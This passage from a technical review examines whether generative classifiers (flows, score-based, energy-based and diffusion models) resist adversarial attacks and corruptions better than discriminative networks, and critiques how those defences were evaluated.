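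The accuracy is impressive for a generative classifier, but the flow models the density less well as a result. A flow trained on likelihood alone needed 2.59 bits per value. Even at β = 1, the description of an image grows by about 260,000 bits, although a label with 1,000 options carries only 10. Storing an image without compression takes 8 bits per value, as does coding it with a density that treats all pixel values as equally likely. From β = 4 upwards, the flow needs more than 8 bits per value, so these versions are poor models of photographs, even though they still classify by comparing densities.

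Mackowiak and colleagues conclude that generative classifiers' better generalisation under shift, reported in earlier work, does not hold on ImageNet. Every flow had a higher corruption error than ResNet-50, and the most generative flows did worst. The flows' lower accuracy on ordinary images explains only part of the gap. On a second measure, which counts only the errors that corruption adds, they still had higher errors, at 113 to 119 compared with 109 for ResNet-50.

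The flows' predictions became slightly less certain on corrupted images than ResNet-50's did. They were also less overconfident on ordinary images. Among predictions with at least 99.7% confidence, about 1.2% were wrong for the flow at β = 1, compared with 2.0% for ResNet-50.

At β = 2, detection worked well for noise, fog and reduced contrast, with an AUROC of at least 0.95, but was worse than chance for changed brightness (0.44), frost (0.43) and snow (0.31). The test seems to depend more on pixel statistics than on image content. When Ardizzone and colleagues used the same kind of test on CIFAR-10, ImageNet photographs shrunk to the same size scored only 0.55, although they show different objects. *The Signal in the Noise* cites a similar case, in which a detector separated CIFAR-10 from celebrity photographs with an AUROC of 0.999 when the researchers enlarged the CIFAR-10 images, which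 blurs them. When they shrank the celebrity photographs instead, the AUROC dropped to 0.502.

The flow's built-in detector is still an advantage over ResNet-50, which has none. But Mackowiak and colleagues did not compare the flow with a ResNet-50 that had a detector added, so their results don't show that a generative classifier is the best way to get a detector.

### Attacks on the ImageNet flow

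Mackowiak and colleagues attacked 200 test images with the Carlini–Wagner method, targeting a randomly chosen wrong class for each. A second version of the attack tries to evade the detector by adding a penalty for moving the image's log-likelihood away from the median for the training images.

| Classifier | Average change per pixel | Confidence in the wrong class | Detection, attack ignores detector (AUROC) | Detection, attack evades detector (AUROC) |
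|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, β = 1 | 0.016 | 100% | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Flow, β = 2 | 0.014 | 100% | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Flow, β = 4 | 0.012 | 96% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Flow, β = 8 | 0.009 | 72% | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Flow, β = 32 | 0.008 | 59% | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Flow, β = ∞ | 0.007 | 61% | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.008 | 67% | – | – |

The attack that ignored the detector succeeded on every image for every classifier, including the flows. Mackowiak and colleagues estimate that a generative classifier requires perturbations about twice as large as ResNet-50 does. This holds at β = 1, where the average change is about 4 of 255 brightness levels instead of 2, but the advantage has disappeared by β = 32. The factor of two is also uncertain, because the attack gave the same weight to causing the error for every image and classifier. Searching for the weight that gives the smallest change would probably find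 smaller perturbations.

The most generative flows, those with β = 1 and β = 2, were also the most confident when they were wrong. The attack only required the target class to score slightly higher than the others, but these flows gave it a probability close to 1. This happened while the attack was shrinking a perturbation that already worked.

Detection is the best result here, but it depends heavily on the attacker. At β = 1, the AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.86 when the attack included a moderate penalty for being detected, and to 0.75 when the penalty was about 15 times as heavy. The AUROC showed no sign of levelling off, so an even heavier penalty might have lowered it further, although the average change had already doubled to 0.031. At β = 2, the setting Mackowiak and colleagues consider the most robust overall, the altered images looked more typical to the detector than real ones.

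Adversarial noise lowers an image's likelihood, and the altered images show that the attack compensated by reducing contrast everywhere. Nalisnick and colleagues had found that reducing contrast raises the likelihood under a flow, so the attack exploited a known flaw.

### From denoising to an exact likelihood

Score-based models instead obtain a density p from its score, the gradient ∇ₓ log p(x), which points in the direction in which the density rises fastest at x. Nobody knows the score of natural photographs, but a network can learn it by removing noise. During training, the network receives a noisy image x + σε, where x is the original image and ε is Gaussian noise scaled by σ, and learns to predict −ε/σ. Many combinations of image and noise could have produced the same noisy image, so the best prediction is an average over all of them. This average equals the score of the density of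 noisy images.

Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, add the noise continuously, from time 0, when the image is clean, to time T, when almost only noise remains:

dx = f(x, t) dt + g(t) dw

Here f is a fixed, non-random drift, g sets how fast noise enters, and w is a random walk. They show that an equation without any randomness gives the same distribution of images at every time t:

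dx/dt = f(x, t) − ½ g(t)² ∇ₓ log p_t(x)

Following this equation turns an image into a vector of noise with the same number of values, and following it backwards recovers the image. The model is therefore a normalizing flow made of infinitely many tiny steps. Writing f̃ for the right-hand side, with the network's estimate in place of the true score, the likelihood is

log p₀(x(0)) = log p_T(x(T)) + ∫₀ᵀ ∇·f̃(x(t), t) dt

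The first term is the density of the final noise vector, which is close to a known Gaussian. The divergence ∇·f̃ measures how fast the equation expands the space around the moving point, and its integral replaces the log-determinant in an ordinary flow.

We can check the formula on a one-dimensional example. Suppose the data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, with f = 0 and g = 1. At time t the variance is 1 + t and the score is −x/(1 + t), so the equation moves each point outwards as x(t) = x(0)√(1 + t). The final log-density is −x(0)²/2 − ½ log(2π(1 + T)). Adding the integral, ½ log(1 + T), gives −x(0)²/2 − ½ log(2π), the log-density of the original Gaussian.

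On CIFAR-10, Song and colleagues reached 2.99 bits per value, a record at the time, compared with 3.35 for Glow. This likelihood is exact in principle, whereas the ELBO is a lower bound, but in practice it is computed by solving the equation numerically and estimating the divergence by random sampling. It is also the likelihood under the equation's density, which can differ from the data's. *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (2022) points out that when the learned score is imperfect, a small denoising error does not guarantee that the two densities are close. Training on this likelihood directly would avoid the problem, but *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) notes that this requires solving the equation at every training step, which can take too much computation for large models.

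### The score-based classifier

Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021) turned such a model into a classifier in *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*. Training one model per class, as in ABS, was unstable and led to overfitting, since each model was trained on only a tenth of the images, so they trained a single network that takes the label as an extra input. To classify an image, they solve the equation once for each of the ten labels and choose the label with the highest likelihood.

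The score-based classifier reached 95.04% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 3.11 bits per value. A discriminative network, WideResNet-28-12, reached 95.42%. The better of the two flows from Fetaya and colleagues reached 84.0% at 3.53 bits, and the one from Ardizzone and colleagues reached 89.7% at 5.25 bits. The score-based model therefore has better accuracy and likelihood than either flow, without a separate classification term in its loss. This shows that generative classifiers don't always have to trade likelihood for accuracy, as the earlier flows did. One plausible reason for the difference is that the label enters those flows only through the Gaussians at the end, whereas in the score-based model it influences every step from image to noise.

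### Noise, blur and attack

Since the two classifiers are almost equally accurate on ordinary images, their accuracies on corrupted ones are comparable. On CIFAR-10-C, which applies corruptions like those described above to CIFAR-10, the score-based classifier averaged 76.24% and the WideResNet 74.42%. Zimmermann and colleagues suspected that a network trained to remove noise has an unfair advantage on noisy images, so they also computed the averages without the three noise corruptions. The score-based classifier then averaged 75.71% and the WideResNet 80.21%. If the 15 usual corruptions count equally, these averages imply roughly 78% against 51% on the noisy images alone. The score-based classifier's higher overall average therefore reflects better handling of noise, not general robustness to shift.

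Varying the training data helps much more than choosing either kind of model. A discriminative network trained with AugMix, which mixes several random alterations of each image, averaged 89.09%. In preliminary experiments, more augmentation raised the score-based classifier's accuracy to about 83%.

The likelihood was also a poor warning sign, because blur, fog and JPEG compression lowered accuracy while raising the likelihood. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that natural images contain less fine detail than coarse structure, so removing fine detail makes almost any image more probable.

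Attacking the classifier takes a lot of computation. The likelihood already contains a derivative of the score, so its gradient requires second derivatives, and one forward and backward pass through the equation took about 90 minutes on a single GPU. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore attacked only 216 images, after checking their gradients against numerical estimates. PGD fooled the classifier on all of them, both at 8/255 in the L-infinity norm and at 0.5 in the L2 norm, so robust accuracy was 0%.

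Although the sample is small, all 216 cases were failures, so the true robust accuracy is very likely below 1.4%. A weak attack cannot have inflated the measured accuracy, because it is zero.

### Why a better density did not help

Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the blending test on 500 pairs of images. Under the earlier flow, blended photographs were on average more likely than real ones, but under the score-based model the likelihood dropped between the two images, as it should. If high likelihood between the classes explained why generative classifiers fail on photographs, the score-based classifier should have resisted the attack. It failed completely, so they rule out that explanation.

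Their conclusion seems right. The explanation suits detectors better than classifiers, because the blending test measures p(x), which cancels when a classifier compares classes. A model can correctly assign low density to images between cats and dogs and still favour the wrong class for an image very close to a real cat.

They offer two other explanations for why the robustness of ABS did not carry over. One is that pixel distance is a useful measure of similarity for digits but a poor one for photographs. The guaranteed radius of ABS depends on that distance, but the score-based likelihood has no such link, so it can change sharply within 8/255 of an image.

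The other explanation builds on work by Chen, Xie and Zhu, who attacked ABS and suspected that a robust generative classifier needs a low-dimensional latent space. The score-based model's final noise vector has 3,072 dimensions, one for each value in the image.

Zimmermann and colleagues did not test these two ideas separately, but the flows on MNIST offer some evidence. Pixel distance works well on digits, yet without a detector those flows were far easier to fool than ABS, so the difficulty of photographs cannot be the only cause. The flows lacked both a likelihood based on distance and a small latent space, and either could explain their failure. The latent-space explanation is harder to reconcile with *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024), which reports a diffusion classifier that resists attacks on CIFAR-10 even though it, too, works with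 noise vectors as large as the image.

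## Energy-based hybrids and adversarial training

The score-based classifier had no robustness despite its excellent density, and adversarial training produces robustness without a density. Some hybrid models combine a density with adversarial training, so the effects of the two can be compared. These models start from an ordinary discriminative network and also use its outputs to define a density.

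### Reading a density from a classifier's outputs

A discriminative network outputs one number per class, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If f(x)[y] is the logit of class y, then

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Σ_c exp(f(x)[c])

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves these probabilities unchanged. Logits of 5 and 2 give the first of two classes a probability of 95%, and so do logits of 105 and 102. The overall level of the logits is therefore free to carry other information. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, used it for the density of the image. Their Joint Energy-based Model (JEM) defines

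p(x, y) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Z

p(x) = Σ_c exp(f(x)[c]) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the total probability 1. Nobody can compute it, because that would require summing over all possible images. But Z is the same for every image, so it cancels when comparing the densities of two images. An image with logits of 105 and 102 has e¹⁰⁰ times the density of one with logits of 5 and 2. The energy of an image is E(x) = −log Σ_c exp(f(x)[c]), so low energy means high density.

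*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) counts joint energy-based models (JEMs) as generative classifiers because they model the joint distribution p(x, y). However, dividing p(x, y) by p(x) gives the standard softmax, so a JEM computes the label exactly as a discriminative network does. Modeling the density can therefore make a JEM more robust only by changing the weights during training.

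### Training by sampling

JEM's training maximises log p(y|x) + log p(x). The first term is the usual classification objective. The second has the gradient

∂ log p(x)/∂θ = E_{x′∼p}[∂E(x′)/∂θ] − ∂E(x)/∂θ

where θ stands for the weights and x′ for images sampled from the model. Each update lowers the energy of real images and raises that of the samples. To get samples, Grathwohl and colleagues used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which starts from random noise and repeats

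xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − (α/2) ∂E(xᵢ)/∂xᵢ + noise

"Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model and You Should Treat It Like ..." generates images during training with Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly moves an image along the model's gradient and adds noise. In theory, the noise should have variance α, which also sets the step size. At useful step sizes, that much noise drowns out the gradient, so the paper sets α to 2 and uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of 1.41. This makes training faster, but the images no longer follow the model's distribution. To save computation, the paper runs only 20 steps per update and usually continues from images generated earlier. Even so, each step takes about as much computation as one update of an ordinary classifier.

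Training regularly diverged. Occasionally, one of the stored images had an unusually high energy, and its gradient was orders of magnitude larger than the others. Neither clipping gradients nor ignoring such images stabilized training without making the model worse. Grathwohl and colleagues had to restart from saved checkpoints, lower the learning rate or run more sampling steps. They also could not monitor the likelihood, because the normalizing constant Z is unknown.

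According to *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026), later versions are more stable but either keep the sampling loop or replace it with a separate generator. *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (2026) still describes sampling as computationally intensive in high dimensions, and says energies drift during training because the gradient depends only on energy differences.

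On CIFAR-10, JEM reached 92.9% accuracy, compared with 93.6% for the same architecture trained only to classify. Its generated images had a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of 38.4, which compares the features of generated and real images (lower is better). When Grathwohl and colleagues trained the class densities p(x|y) directly, without a separate classification term, accuracy fell to 30.1%. JEM's density was less affected by the likelihood paradox than Glow's. It detected images of house numbers as out-of-distribution with an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.05 for Glow and 0.93 for the confidence of an ordinary classifier.

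### JEM under attack

Grathwohl and colleagues added an optional purification defence, based on the off-manifold conjecture, that runs a few SGLD steps from the input before classifying the result. They tested JEM with 0, 1 and 10 such steps on 300 images. Their PGD attack used 20 restarts and followed the gradient through the sampler, averaged over five random runs. They also ran the gradient-free Boundary and Pointwise attacks.

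Even without purification, JEM was considerably more robust than an ordinary network, and adding purification steps made it more robust still. It was nonetheless less robust than adversarially trained networks at many perturbation sizes. PGD was more effective than the gradient-free attacks, so Grathwohl and colleagues concluded that vanishing gradients did not explain JEM's robustness. As with deep Bayes, this check can reveal gradient masking but cannot rule it out.

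Chen and colleagues later ran AutoAttack on JEM, using 512 CIFAR-10 images, to compare it with their diffusion classifier. JEM's accuracy was 92.90% on unaltered images, 8.20% under L-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255, and 26.37% under L2 perturbations of up to 0.5. The best adversarially trained networks they tested had 70.90% and 84.77% accuracy under the same two attacks, although these networks were larger and trained on extra images from a diffusion model. JEM was therefore more robust than the score-based classifier, which had zero accuracy under attack, but much less robust than the adversarially trained networks.

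JEM's limited robustness may come from its SGLD training rather than from the density it learns. Grathwohl and colleagues note that this training resembles adversarial training. Both methods follow a gradient to an image that strongly activates the network, then adjust the weights to weaken that response. The PGD search used in adversarial training starts from a real image and stays close to it, while SGLD starts from noise.

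Two other models help to separate these explanations. HybViT maximises the same sum as JEM but learns log p(x) as a diffusion model, without SGLD. Chen and colleagues measured its accuracy as 95.90% on unaltered images and 0% under attack in both norms. ACET learns no density. It alters images from outside the dataset until the network becomes confident about them, then trains the network to be uncertain about the altered images. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020) found in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* that ACET kept more than 50% accuracy under L2 attacks of size 0.5 and beat JEM without purification in every test. The networks differ in other ways, but both results suggest that the attack-like training matters more than the density.

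### Training class densities on attacks

Yin (2022), in *Generative Robust Classification*, built a generative classifier directly from adversarial training. It has ten small networks, one per CIFAR-10 class. Network k outputs a number d_k(x) and learns to distinguish unaltered images of class k from perturbed images of the other nine classes. It maximises

E_{x∼class k}[ log σ(d_k(x)) ] + E_{x∼other classes}[ min_{‖x′−x‖≤ε} log(1 − σ(d_k(x′))) ]

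where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The minimum is the attack, which changes each foreign image to look as much like class k to the network as possible. Yin interprets d_k as the log-density of class k up to an unknown constant. The classifier picks the class with the highest d_k, and fitting the ten constants hardly changed its accuracy.

This classifier was less accurate than an adversarially trained discriminative network of similar total size on unaltered images (88.12% versus 90.83%) but more accurate under attacks with an L2 limit of 0.5 (72.27% versus 70.17%). Its lead grew with larger perturbations, even though Yin had trained it with a limit of 0.3 and the discriminative network with 0.5. It also generated better images, with an FID of 50.38 versus 61.84.

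The training offers a simpler explanation for the robustness than Yin's suggestion that capturing the class distributions leads to more meaningful features. To make the classifier call a dog a cat, an attacker can raise the cat network's output on a picture of a dog, and that network was trained against exactly this attack. It is also questionable whether d_k captures the density of class k. Without perturbations, the best possible d_k would be the logarithm of the ratio between the density of class k and that of the other classes, which is what a discriminative "cat or not" classifier learns.

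The two-point lead could also disappear under other attacks or against stronger baselines. Yin used an attack that Tramèr and colleagues had designed for an earlier version of the method, but not AutoAttack. A larger discriminative network trained by Augustin and colleagues reached 92.43% on unaltered images and 75.73% under AutoAttack. Yin also tried perturbing the images of class k itself, but only for one class. This made the network better at separating perturbed images and worse at separating unaltered ones.

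### Adding a density to a robust network

In *Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling*, Korst and Asadulaev (2022) found that adversarial training made JEM more stable and more robust. In *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed SGLD altogether using Dual Adversarial Training (DAT), a method that first appeared in *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training* (2025).

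DAT starts with an adversarially trained discriminative network and continues training it with an added density term. PGD, with no limit on how far it can move an image, alters photographs from outside the dataset until they have low energy. The network then learns to give real training images low energy and these altered images high energy. The loss flattens out once the network separates the two confidently, so a single extreme image cannot destabilize training as it did in JEM, and none of the researchers' runs diverged.

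The drawback of this stability is that the model does not learn a true density. Yin and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, the energy is zero for every image in the region where real data lie, so it shows which images are possible but not how common they are.

The table shows their CIFAR-10 results, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack at an L2 perturbation size of 0.5. SADA-JEM is a 2023 version of JEM that smooths the energy function and does not train on attacks.

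| Training | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| SADA-JEM: density, no attacks | 95.5% | 31.93% | 9.41 |
| Adversarial training only | 92.34% | 75.73% | 33.04 |
| DAT, same image augmentation | 92.68% | 75.93% | 15.35 |
| DAT, milder augmentation for the density term | 91.86% | 75.66% | 9.07 |

Adding the density term more than halves the FID but changes robust accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. SADA-JEM generates images about as well as the last version of DAT, yet its robust accuracy is 44 points lower. In these models, robustness comes almost entirely from training on attacks. Giving the density term more weight lowered robust accuracy slightly, to 75.11%. A term that learned the full density might behave differently, but these results give no reason to expect that it would make the models much more robust.

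(The same paper lists a robust accuracy of 40.5% for JEM, well above the 26.37% from Chen and colleagues. Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a gap, so the tests probably used different versions of JEM or of the attack. Either figure is far below 75%.)

The density did not help with distribution shift either. DAT's average error on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C was 19.84%, compared with 19.63% for adversarial training alone.

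On ImageNet, DAT's large gain in robustness disappeared when it was trained against the same type of attack as the network it started from. With the ConvNeXt-L architecture, DAT kept 56.40% accuracy at an L2 size of 3, compared with 33.38% for the original network, which had been trained against L-infinity attacks. When Yin and colleagues trained DAT against L-infinity attacks too, it did slightly worse than the original at 4/255, with 57.94% compared with 59.40%. Accuracy on unaltered images also fell, from 78.25% to 76.58%, while the FID improved from 44.46 to 4.11.

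### Does robustness depend on energy?

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Classifier Can Do More*, argue that energy and robustness are closely linked. They measured how much an attack changes an image's energy. The average change was 10.18 for an ordinary network, 5.93 for JEM and 1.46 for an adversarially trained network. Accuracy under PGD rose in the same order, from 0.06% to 7.28% to 55.08%. Their method, EB-JDAT, searches for nearby images with high energy and trains the network to lower their energy to that of the original. It reduced the average change to 0.89 and raised accuracy under PGD to 66.12%.

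This still trains on attacks, but with a different target. The link is also weaker evidence than it seems, because their plots show the joint energy E(x, y), which is the negative logit of the correct class. Lowering that logit is the most direct way to cause an error, so failed attacks will tend to change it less. The overall energy E(x) can move the other way. Yin and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that untargeted attacks lower it, which means the network assigns the altered image a higher probability, whereas the off-manifold conjecture predicts a lower one.

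Jiang and colleagues also report 68.76% accuracy under AutoAttack, higher than under PGD. AutoAttack should normally reduce accuracy at least as much as PGD, so the PGD figure is safer to use.

### Robust networks that generate images

Adversarially trained networks can generate images without being trained to. In 2019, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues produced recognisable images by following the gradient of a class score in a robust classifier, and filled in missing parts of pictures the same way. In an ordinary network, following the gradient mostly produces noise. They argue that adversarial training prevents the network from relying on details that people cannot see, so raising a class score requires adding visible features of that class.

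Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, use energy to explain why these classifiers can generate images. Adversarial training lowers the energy of perturbed images near real ones, which flattens the energy function around the data. On this account, adversarial training gives a classifier some of the properties of a density model, so the fact that a robust classifier generates good images is not evidence that density modeling made it robust.

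Yin and colleagues report an FID of 28.41 for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in their main comparison, better than JEM's 38.4. However, they started from real photographs, while JEM has the harder task of starting from noise. The ability to generate images also varies between networks. For the ImageNet ConvNeXt-L trained against L-infinity attacks, the best FID, 44.46, came from zero gradient steps, which means the network had not changed the photographs being scored.

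## The Robust Diffusion Classifier on CIFAR-10

In the energy-based hybrids, nearly all the robustness came from adversarial training. Chen and colleagues report a generative classifier for CIFAR-10 that resists attacks without it. Their Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC) uses an existing diffusion model and picks the label under which the model best predicts the noise added to an image. They report that RDC is more robust than the best adversarially trained network they compared it with.

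### Scoring a label by its diffusion loss

A diffusion model is a generative model that learns to remove noise. In training, it receives a noisy version of an image x,

x_t = √α_t · x + σ_t · ε

where ε is Gaussian noise with as many values as the image. The noise level t runs from 1, where the image is almost clean, to T, where almost nothing of it remains. A network ε_θ(x_t, t, y) takes the noisy image, the noise level and a label y, and predicts ε. To generate an image of class y, one starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time. The exact-likelihood classifier from 2021, which had 0% robust accuracy, uses the same kind of network, since the predicted noise divided by −σ_t is an estimate of the score.

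The diffusion loss under label y is the average error of these predictions:

L_y(x) = E_{ε,t}[ w_t ‖ε_θ(x_t, t, y) − ε‖² ]

With suitable weights w_t, −L_y(x) plus a small constant is the ELBO, a lower bound on log p(x|y). A low loss under "cat" therefore means that the image has a high likelihood as a cat. If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

p(y|x) ≈ exp(−L_y(x)) / Σ_c exp(−L_c(x))

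Suppose two classes have losses of 12.0 and 14.3. The first class is about 10 (e^2.3) times as probable as the second, so its probability is about 91%.

The formula uses the bound in place of the likelihood. Chen and colleagues justify this by assuming that the gap between the two is close to zero for every class. A weaker assumption would be enough, since a gap of the same size for every class would cancel. If the gap differs between classes, it can change the predicted label, as it can for a variational autoencoder.

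Chen and colleagues estimate the loss by evaluating the network at every noise level, with one random draw of noise at each. Using more draws improved neither accuracy nor robustness. Estimating the loss for all ten labels takes 9.76 seconds per image on one GPU, compared with 0.01 seconds for an ordinary network.

### Purification before classification

When Chen and colleagues attacked this plain diffusion classifier, they found that its losses on the altered images were much larger than those of an ideal model. They suspected that the model estimates the density badly there, or that the gap between the bound and the likelihood is large. The RDC therefore first moves the image to a more probable one nearby, a form of purification that they call likelihood maximization. It looks for

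min L(x̂) subject to ‖x̂ − x‖_∞ ≤ 8/255

where L is the diffusion loss without a label, because the classifier does not yet know the label. The search takes five gradient steps with momentum, and each step uses one random noise level and one random draw of noise. In a test on 100 images, a tighter limit left too much of the attack in place, and a looser one probably moved images into other classes. The chosen limit equals the attacker's limit in the main test, so the setting owes something to that threat model, although Chen and colleagues kept it for the other attacks.

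The second change makes classification faster. Chen and colleagues widened the last layer of the network so that it predicts the noise for all ten labels at once. This multi-head network was only 60% accurate when trained in the usual way, because its predictions for the different labels were almost identical. They fixed this by training it to reproduce the original network's prediction for each label. The whole procedure then takes 1.43 seconds per image.

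### Results on 512 images

Chen and colleagues tested the classifiers on 512 random CIFAR-10 test images, mostly with AutoAttack. They also used StAdv, a spatial attack that shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values. The two adversarially trained networks in the table also learned from images generated by a diffusion model. In the table, DiffPure, an earlier purifier, cleans images for an ordinary discriminative network.

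| Classifier | Unaltered images | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | Spatial distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, L-infinity | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 2.93% |
| Adversarial training, L2 | 95.90% | 53.32% | 84.77% | 5.08% |
| DiffPure + discriminative network | 90.97% | 44.53% | 72.65% | 12.89% |
| Likelihood maximization + discriminative network | 87.89% | 71.68% | 75.00% | 87.50% |
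| Plain diffusion classifier | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% | 93.55% |
| RDC | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 89.45% |

Under L-infinity attacks, the RDC is almost 5 percentage points ahead of the best adversarially trained network. Its more distinctive strength is that it resists both L-infinity and L2 attacks. The network trained on L-infinity attacks is 15 points behind the one trained on L2 attacks when both face L2 attacks, and the L2 network is 18 points behind when both face L-infinity attacks. The RDC beats each network on the type of attack it wasn't trained on, leading the L-infinity network by 12 points under L2 attacks and the L2 network by 22 points under L-infinity attacks.

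The even better results against spatial attacks are hard to believe. The plain diffusion classifier has exactly the same accuracy with and without the attack, while L-infinity perturbations make it fail on more than half of all images. When an attack causes no additional errors on about 480 correctly classified images, it is more likely that the attack failed than that the defence is perfect. StAdv works well against the adversarially trained networks, but its settings may not suit a diffusion classifier.

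The RDC also came first in smaller tests on other datasets. On 128 images from CIFAR-100, it kept 53.12% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 42.67% for the best adversarially trained network. On 256 images from a nine-class version of ImageNet, it kept 58.40% at 4/255, compared with 56.64%, a difference of four or five images.

### How much of this is generative classification?

Likelihood maximization can purify inputs for any classifier, so its contribution can be separated from that of Bayes' rule. The table combines results from several of Chen and colleagues' experiments at 8/255. The 0% for an undefended network comes from Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*.

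| Classifier | No purification | DiffPure | Likelihood maximization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative network | 0% | 53.52% | 71.68% |
| Diffusion classifier | 35.94% | 69.92% | 75.67% |

(DiffPure's 53.52% is from an appendix of the RDC paper. It is 9 points higher than in the main comparison, and Chen and colleagues do not explain the difference.)

When likelihood maximization is used to purify the inputs, replacing the discriminative network with the diffusion classifier adds only 4 points. A purified discriminative network already does slightly better than adversarial training, so most of the main result does not depend on generative classification. Generative classification matters more under L2 attacks, where the diffusion classifier reaches 76.95% without purification and purification adds 5 points.

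The plain classifier's results are also easier to trust, because AutoAttack can follow its gradient directly, while purification makes the gradient harder to follow. These results show that scoring labels by diffusion loss makes a classifier considerably more robust than an ordinary network, but only about half as accurate as an adversarially trained one under L-infinity attacks.

Likelihood maximization, the purifier, originally computed each gradient step from all noise levels, and it kept only 2.34% accuracy under attack when placed in front of a discriminative network. Using one random noise level per step raised this to 71.68%, although both versions follow the same gradient on average. This raises the concern that the randomness misleads the attack. Chen and colleagues argue that it does not, because they averaged over 100 random runs when measuring the gradient's variability. They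 argue that the randomness instead smooths out the small regions where errors occur.

Another explanation is that the attack suits the first version better. The attack ignores how the purifier changes an image, and this shortcut becomes less accurate as the changes grow. The first version, which uses all noise levels, probably changes images very little, since its accuracy on unaltered images is 95.04%, about the same as without a purifier. With one random level, accuracy falls to 87.89%, which suggests larger changes.

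### An ideal classifier that has stored the answers

Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. They derive the network with the lowest possible diffusion loss on a given set of images and use it as a classifier. It scores class y by

−E_{ε,t}[ (α_t/σ_t²) ‖Σᵢ sᵢ (x − xᵢ)‖² ]

where the xᵢ are the stored images of class y. The weights sᵢ add up to 1 and are largest for the stored images most similar to the noisy input. The classifier thus compares the input with real images and picks the class that is closest. Under AutoAttack it had 100% robust accuracy, which Chen and colleagues take as support for the idea that accurate density estimation leads to robustness.

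However, the stored images include the test images with their correct labels. At 8/255, an altered picture of a cat is at most 1.7 away from its original in L2 distance, and the original is stored under "cat". At low noise levels, which have the largest weights, the classifier behaves like a nearest-neighbour search. It would misclassify the altered picture only if a stored image of another class were closer to it than the original, which is possible only if that image lies within about 3.5 of the original. The perfect score therefore shows that photographs of different classes are far apart compared with the size of the attack. It does not show that a better density would make a model trained on other photographs robust, and an excellent density did not help the exact-likelihood classifier.

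### DiffPure and its re-evaluations

How far to trust the RDC's purification depends on how well similar defences have held up. DiffPure, which Weili Nie and colleagues published in 2022, adds moderate noise to an image to drown out the perturbation, removes the noise with a diffusion model, and passes the result to an ordinary network. Nie and colleagues reported about 71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, close to the best adversarially trained networks.

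Backpropagating through many denoising steps takes a lot of memory, so Nie and colleagues used an approximate gradient. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, questioned whether attacks designed for adversarially trained networks were strong enough to test diffusion-based defences. Chen and colleagues then computed exact gradients for DiffPure, averaged them over ten random runs and took larger attack steps. Robust accuracy fell from 71.29% to 44.53%, but under L2 attacks it fell only from 80.60% to 75.59%.

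Other groups found similar figures. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a re-evaluation that found 45.83%. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, saved the intermediate images during purification and recomputed each step when they needed its gradient. This gives the exact gradient with constant memory use, but takes about twice the computing time. DiffPure's robust accuracy was about 42% on 510 images.

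Du and colleagues also attacked DiffPure with BPDA, treating the purifier as the identity function when computing gradients. DiffPure kept 86% accuracy, about twice its accuracy under attack with exact gradients. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why BPDA is a weak attack here. The identity is a fair approximation of blurring or compression, which barely change an image, but diffusion purifiers substantially alter even unattacked images.

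Researchers disagree about why attacks on DiffPure succeed. Chen and colleagues observed that attacks could not make the diffusion model produce an image of another class. They concluded that the remaining perturbation fools the discriminative network, which was one of their reasons for replacing it. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) argue in *DiffBreak* that gradient attacks mainly exploit the diffusion model and push its outputs towards an adversarial distribution. If they are right, a diffusion-based purifier gives an attacker another component to exploit, whatever classifier follows it.

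Randomness also accounts for part of the apparent robustness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tests attackers who know the random draws, and concludes that diffusion purifiers mostly evade the attack and do little to remove the perturbation. *DiffAttack* (2023) finds that adding less noise makes DiffPure-like defences easier to break, partly because the attacker's gradients become easier to compute. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) consider the attacker's standard way of handling randomness, averaging gradients over random runs, ineffective against these purifiers.

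*DiffHammer* and *DiffBreak* also criticise tests that purify each altered image only once. A real attacker can submit the same image repeatedly until purification fails. If each run has an independent 10% chance of an error, there is about a 65% chance that at least one of ten attempts will succeed. Kassis and colleagues report that diffusion purification collapses when an evaluation allows repeated attempts.

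### How strong were the attacks on the RDC?

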